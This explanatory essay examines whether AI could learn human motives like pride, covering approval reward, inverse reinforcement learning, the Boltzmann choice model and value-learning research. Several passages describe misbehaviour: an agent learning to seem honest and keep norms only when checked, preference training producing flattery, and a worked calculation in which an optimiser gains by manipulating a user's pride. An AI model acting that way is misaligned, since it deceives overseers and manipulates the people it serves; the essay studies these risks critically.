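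*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that such a close copy may be unnecessary. An AI's virtues need not resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour on every input that gives the AI a chance to go rogue. But the essay concedes that some standard worries remain. For example, an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its virtues did not rule out.

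### Whether pride would survive great power

Byrnes himself has "strong concerns" that approval reward would not work in artificial general intelligence (AI that could work out for itself how to do almost anything people can do), though he has no proof that it would fail.

One problem is that a very capable agent might seek approval only from other agents like itself. A reader observed that people do not care whether birds support their choice of lunch, and such an agent might regard human opinions in the same way.

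Another is that pride may depend on some fear of exposure. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes presents this as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him. An agent far more capable than any human could make discovery so unlikely that picturing it would no longer deter the agent. The optimist replies that Byrnes hates the idea of being caught in a lie even by someone who would hardly mind, yet is happy to annoy people in public when he is sure he is right. He seems to care more about being honest and correct than about how people react. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the designers set them up correctly.

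Rewarding an agent whenever Hugh approves of it, the obvious method, could teach it the wrong lesson, because every reward would follow Hugh's approval but only some would follow honesty. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He would rather start with something the agent enjoys for its own sake. A person who hates confusion and loves to understand things may come to admire people who explain them clearly, and then take pride in being clear and honest too. Byrnes's favourite plan, which he expects to fail, is to give an agent a similar temperament so that it can advise people about the dangers of more powerful AI.

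The imagined audience can also be wrong. A reader of the essay about Alex asked what would correct an agent whose imagined approval had drifted from what was good. Byrnes replied that he was not offering a plan, only studying a motive that some people evidently have, since they act on their principles even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them. That is a reason to study the motive, but it doesn't answer the reader's question. The real Hugh could correct Alex's idea of him, but the more his corrections matter to Alex, the more Alex gains by learning to please him.

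### Language models

Byrnes finds it unsurprising that large language models show some of the behaviour typical of people with approval reward, because they learn much of what they do by imitating human text. Optimists take this behaviour as a sign that AI can be made safe, while pessimists think it is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence. He still attributed their abilities mostly to imitation in July 2026, judging by the title of his essay "LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL".

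One of Byrnes's readers agrees that models pick up approval-seeking from human text, but warns that later training will not automatically preserve it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The reader calls this almost pure approval reward and says that too much of it produces flattery. But by Byrnes's distinction, it is closer to the engineer's button, because the raters reward answers they can see. A model trained to win their approval has a reason to flatter them, but no particular reason to follow a norm in private.

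Researchers could put a model in a situation where breaking a norm would help it finish a task and it had good reason to think nobody would check. They could run this test before and after training the model with human ratings. If the trained model kept the norm only when it expected someone to check, the training would have produced the motive that Byrnes predicts for the robot. If it also kept the norm in private, that would be encouraging, but it would not show that the model had anything like approval reward. The model could be imitating the many people in human writing who keep norms out of habit or fear of God.

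## Learning such motives from what people do and say

An agent might learn what a proud person wants by watching her, even if nobody can yet build pride into the agent. The main method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and searching for a reward function that would make that behaviour worthwhile. The agent can then pursue that reward in situations nobody has demonstrated.

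Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Its designers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Founders provide far less evidence of their motives than drivers, who choose routes every day, because a founder may receive only one serious offer for her company in her life.

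### The Boltzmann model

People do not always make the same choice in the same situation, so the learner needs a rule that connects utility to choice but allows some variation. The most common rule in machine learning is the Boltzmann model:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If one of two options has an expected utility higher by d, she chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is very large she almost always chooses the better option.

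Machine learning researchers usually treat the variation as noise in the person's decisions. Economists have long used the same formula, but Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume the person always picks what is best for her and the observer cannot see all her reasons. The difference matters for pride. If a founder turns down one of ten buyers who offer the same price, a researcher might record a mistake when she refused because that buyer had laughed at her.

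### Two founders who make the same choice

Overconfidence can tempt a founder who wants only money to turn down a job paying 100 for a company with an even chance of paying 130 a year or nothing. Suppose Dora is such a founder and thinks her chance of success is 0.8. Ellen has the same choice and knows the true chance, but she wants people to remember her, and a successful company with her name on it is worth another 78 to her. Keeping the company is therefore worth

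0.8 × 130 = 104 to Dora and 0.5 × (130 + 78) = 104 to Ellen.

If β is 0.5, each woman turns down the job with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. An observer who sees them both turn it down learns nothing about which of them wants to be remembered. If he assumes that both know the true odds, a common assumption in economics, he will conclude that Dora gets 39 from her company besides money. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can in this way absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

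Now a buyer offers to run each company under his own name. He will pay the founder 10 a year for certain, and still pay her 130 a year if the business succeeds. The sale is worth 104 + 10 = 114 to Dora, who accepts with probability 0.99. It is worth 65 + 10 = 75 to Ellen, whose chance of accepting is about one in two million. The founders disagree because a buyer can change the name without changing the odds of success, whereas the believer and the doubter who killed their cattle would have agreed about every bet.

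The observer has to choose the offer carefully. Offering a fixed sum for the company and its name would not distinguish the founders, because both would compare that sum with 104.

### Rewards that fit the past and mislead about the future

Many reward functions can fit a person's behaviour, even when the observer knows her beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of each choice's probability always fits perfectly. Like the function of ones and zeros, this reward only restates the behaviour.

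Other reward functions look more sensible but fail when the world changes. Suppose giving a newspaper interview causes Anna 3 units of trouble and gives her an even chance of a bank loan worth 10. One reward function assigns 10 to the loan. Another assigns 5 to the interview itself and nothing to the loan. Both make an interview worth 5 − 3 = 2, so both predict that she will keep giving them. If the banks then stop considering reputation, an interview is worth −3 under the first function but still 2 under the second. Anna would stop, but an agent that had learned the second function would keep booking interviews for her.

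Watching the founder both before and after the banks change their policy helps to identify her motives. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two environments that work differently enough can determine its rewards up to a constant. An observer who already knows the rewards can instead infer beliefs. In a study that Rawat and Rust cite, economists inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that the players wanted to win the game, but observers cannot take a founder's goal for granted in this way.

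Sometimes an observer does not need to know an agent's goal to predict what it might do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take when the observer is uncertain how it understands the world, and gives guarantees for certain new situations.

### People who may be bad at getting what they want

So far the observer has assumed that people pursue their goals fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

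Ellen may plan well and want to be remembered. She may instead want to be forgotten, but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Or she may want nothing and act from habit. Watching her in more situations will not show which explanation is right, because all three can match everything she would ever do.

A natural response is to choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. A program that already describes Ellen's behaviour needs only a few more lines to give her a reward of 1 for whatever she does. A believable account needs extra information about when she makes mistakes and how large they are, so it is probably longer. They argue for this last step informally, without proving it. A more basic problem is that reversing the sign of both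 the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so an account in which Ellen wants to be forgotten is about as simple as one in which she wants to be remembered.

Their example of a poker player makes the ambiguity seem less far-fetched. She has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet, which could serve either of two opposite goals. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that he has an even better hand. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether she was studying the cards or Bob, but we would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

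People guess each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. A system that learns people's motives would need such assumptions too.

Several researchers have since tried to supply them. One method starts by assuming that people are nearly rational, then adjusts the planner to fit their systematic errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. This assumption rules out an Ellen who works hard to defeat her own purposes, and it gives more weight to decisions people have thought about longer.

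That extra weight could be a mistake when the motive is pride. People were angrier with the hospital director who hesitated between money and a child's life than with the one who decided quickly. Likewise, a founder may refuse her rival's offer at once because she would be ashamed even to consider it. A learner that gave less weight to quick decisions would underrate one of the clearest signs of her pride.

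### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Suppose the learner correctly infers that selling to this rival would lower the founder's utility by 120, not counting the money. If the rival then apologises in public, the learner can't tell from that number whether she will now sell, because it doesn't include her reason for refusing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it means only that one option is better than another. To predict her answer, the learner needs the thick concept she applied, which here might be humiliation.

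An engineer could make "humiliating" an input to the utility function and give it a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this can be useful but oversimplifies how people apply such concepts. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, a person has to work out what somebody was trying to do and whether the act helped. To judge whether a sale is humiliating, the founder might consider what the buyer thinks of her, whether he has made amends and who will hear about the sale.

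They therefore propose that researchers model a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately under each concept. She then weighs these judgements against one another, or "commensurates" them, and may leave some options unranked if she cannot. Finally, she decides what to do.

Suppose the rival offers 200 for a company worth 100 to the founder. Selling is better for her in money but much worse in dignity. Any of the ways below of comparing the two could lead her to refuse, but her response to a new offer would depend on which one she uses.

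| How she compares money and dignity | He offers 300 | He apologises and still offers 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the humiliation as a loss of 120 | Sells | Sells |
| Puts dignity before any sum | Refuses | Sells |
| Cannot compare them | May still be undecided | Sells |

The last column assumes that the apology removes the humiliation completely. If she still refused, the learner would have misidentified the concept she was applying.

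The three stages describe a proud refusal better than a single number does, but they are harder to learn from behaviour because the learner has to infer the concepts and the method of comparison as well as the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not provide enough information. They suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for words like "humiliating", having learned from human writing how people use them.

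A learner can at least let people say that they cannot compare two options. Researchers usually discard such answers, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues use them to learn a separate reward for each of several objectives in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). A designer must specify the number of objectives in advance. They also prove that any model meeting their basic requirements makes the fitting problem non-convex, so the usual search methods may settle on a poor solution.

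### Valuing one thing for the sake of another

A person's values also depend on each other. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a woman who gets vaccinated because she does not want flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but de Font-Reaulx argues that it cannot record that she wants the vaccination for the sake of avoiding flu. A learner might therefore conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

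He proposes to keep the two sources of value separate. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value in itself and Impact(o, x) is the expected value it adds by making another outcome x more or less likely. Leaving aside the trouble it causes her, an interview is worth 0 + 10 × 0.5 = 5 to Anna, all of it from the loan. If Beth values the publicity itself at 5 and does not need a loan, an interview is worth 5 + 0 = 5 to her. A learner that stores only the total cannot tell them apart, but one that stores both parts can predict that only Anna will stop when the banks lose interest.

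The criticism is fair if a learner assigns a number to everything a person values, including the means to her ends. It is too strong as a claim about expected utility theory, which can distinguish Anna from Beth by assigning utilities only to ends and representing means through probabilities.

De Font-Reaulx hopes that this structure will help machines predict what people want in situations they have never faced. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. Similarly, if a machine had learned that a founder wanted her name to last so that people would admire her work, it could infer that she did not want it to last on an empty shell company. But means and ends do not explain everything she cares about. She may think it shameful to sell shoddy goods even if nobody thinks less of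 her for it, and the machine would still have to learn what she considers shoddy.

### Preferences pooled from many people

Companies that train language models usually collect many people's judgements of the models' answers and fit one reward function to all of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why describing the answers in more detail can make fitting a single function harder.

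Suppose three people rank possible replies to the founder's rival: a cutting refusal, a polite refusal and an acceptance. The first admires defiance and ranks them in that order. The second dislikes rudeness and ranks the polite refusal first, the acceptance second and the cutting refusal last. The third would take the money, but thinks that if the founder refuses, she should enjoy it, so he ranks the acceptance first, the cutting refusal second and the polite refusal last. Two of the three prefer the cutting refusal to the polite one, two prefer the polite refusal to the acceptance, and two prefer the acceptance to the cutting refusal.

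No set of scores can fit this circle. Under the Boltzmann model with a β of 1, a two-to-one majority requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three differences would have to add up to about 2.08. But score differences around a circle always add up to zero, because the circle ends at the score where it started.

A model that records only whether a reply refuses the offer avoids the circle. Refusals and acceptances then each win half the time on average, which equal scores fit exactly. But both refusals must get the same score, so the model can't show that people prefer the cutting one. Dong and colleagues prove that the total error always divides into these two parts, the information lost by leaving out detail and the disagreement that appears when detail is included. In their experiments with real preference data, the error was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

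Each of the three judges has a consistent ranking, and the circle appears only when someone combines their rankings. The result is therefore not an objection to representing one person's pride with a single score. In Broome's example of Rome and the mountains, one man's own preferences ran in a circle, and describing the outcomes more fully removed it.

### Asking people why

Asking people a single question might reveal a motive that years of watching them could not. If an interviewer asked Anna and Beth why they wanted to be famous, Anna could mention the bank.

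In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) build a reward function by asking a person questions. The designer lists what the person wants from a task, then keeps asking why each item matters until the answers reach basic objectives. For a car journey, avoiding traffic is a way to save time, and avoiding tolls is a way to save money. The designer then finds a measurable quantity to represent each basic objective and works out how much weight to give it by asking the person to choose between imaginary journeys. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

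Like the survey about dividing a prize between one's own care and one's heirs, these imaginary choices show how much people value each thing but not why. The earlier questions are meant to find out why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss methods, such as moral graph elicitation, for learning what principles people think an assistant should follow. Researchers could use these methods to decide how an assistant ought to treat a proud user without explaining what she is proud of.

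Shi and Knox's method would be harder to apply to a legacy than to a car journey. Counting mentions of a founder's name, for example, would reward an agent for causing a scandal. Shi and Knox recommend using several measures, so that an agent cannot easily manipulate them all. They add the weighted measures together. This would not suit a founder who wants her name on good products and off bad ones, unless the designer thought to include a measure that combines the use of her name with product quality.

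People's answers may be wrong, too. Most of the students who changed how long they kept an arm in cold water denied doing so deliberately. Founders may be embarrassed to admit that they want fame. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say they value. An interviewer can check a stated reason by using it to predict a choice. If Beth says that she cares about her name and not about control, the interviewer could offer her a deal that keeps her name on the company but removes her from its management.

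### Whether an assistant should pursue a person's pride

Even if a learner found out what a founder was proud of and how she wanted people to remember her, it would still be unclear whether an AI assistant should try to maximize her pride and legacy.

The best reason to do so is that the life and the money are hers. An assistant that follows the norms of its role applies standards that other people have agreed on, and they may think pride is childish and monuments are vain. If she understands that refusing her rival will cost her 100 and still wants to refuse, an assistant that keeps urging her to reconsider is serving their values instead of hers. Her claim is even stronger for her legacy, because after her death she can no longer insist on what she wanted. An optimiser can also avoid being reckless by remaining uncertain about her wishes and asking her whenever the answer matters.

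The best reason to refuse is that an optimiser can also score well by changing what she is proud of. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen. Suppose protecting the founder's company would be worth 10 to her. The assistant could instead persuade her to take pride in something trivial and easy to provide, which would distract her slightly and reduce the value of the company to 9.9. If the assistant sees a 1 per cent chance that the new pride reflects what she really wanted all along, and satisfying it would be worth 50, then persuading her has an expected value of

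0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 9.9 = 10.3.

This is more than 10, so the optimiser should persuade her.

A good human assistant would not try to adjust a person's pride. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI assistant should meet the same standard. It should admit that it is unsure what the person values, help her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, let her values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. It would still learn her preferences, but the norms of its role would limit how it used them.

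These norms also make it easier to handle wants that depend on false beliefs, a problem de Font-Reaulx raises. Suppose the founder refuses to sell because she wrongly believes the rival laughed at her. An optimiser has to choose between the refusal she wants and the sale she would want if she knew the truth, whereas a good assistant can tell her the truth and let her decide.

People can often agree about a role even when they disagree about a result. The three judges of the founder's reply, for example, could all accept that the assistant should explain what she would give up with each reply and then write the one she chooses. This is an answer to a critic who might object that engineers also have to learn the norms of a role from people, and that people's judgements of a good answer may be circular.

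That agreement is less useful once she is dead and cannot choose. Suppose she left instructions to keep her name on the company, and eighty years later it starts to sell shoddy goods. An assistant that followed her instructions exactly would keep the name. One that had learned why she wanted it there would have a reason to remove it, but nobody could ask her whether it had understood her correctly.
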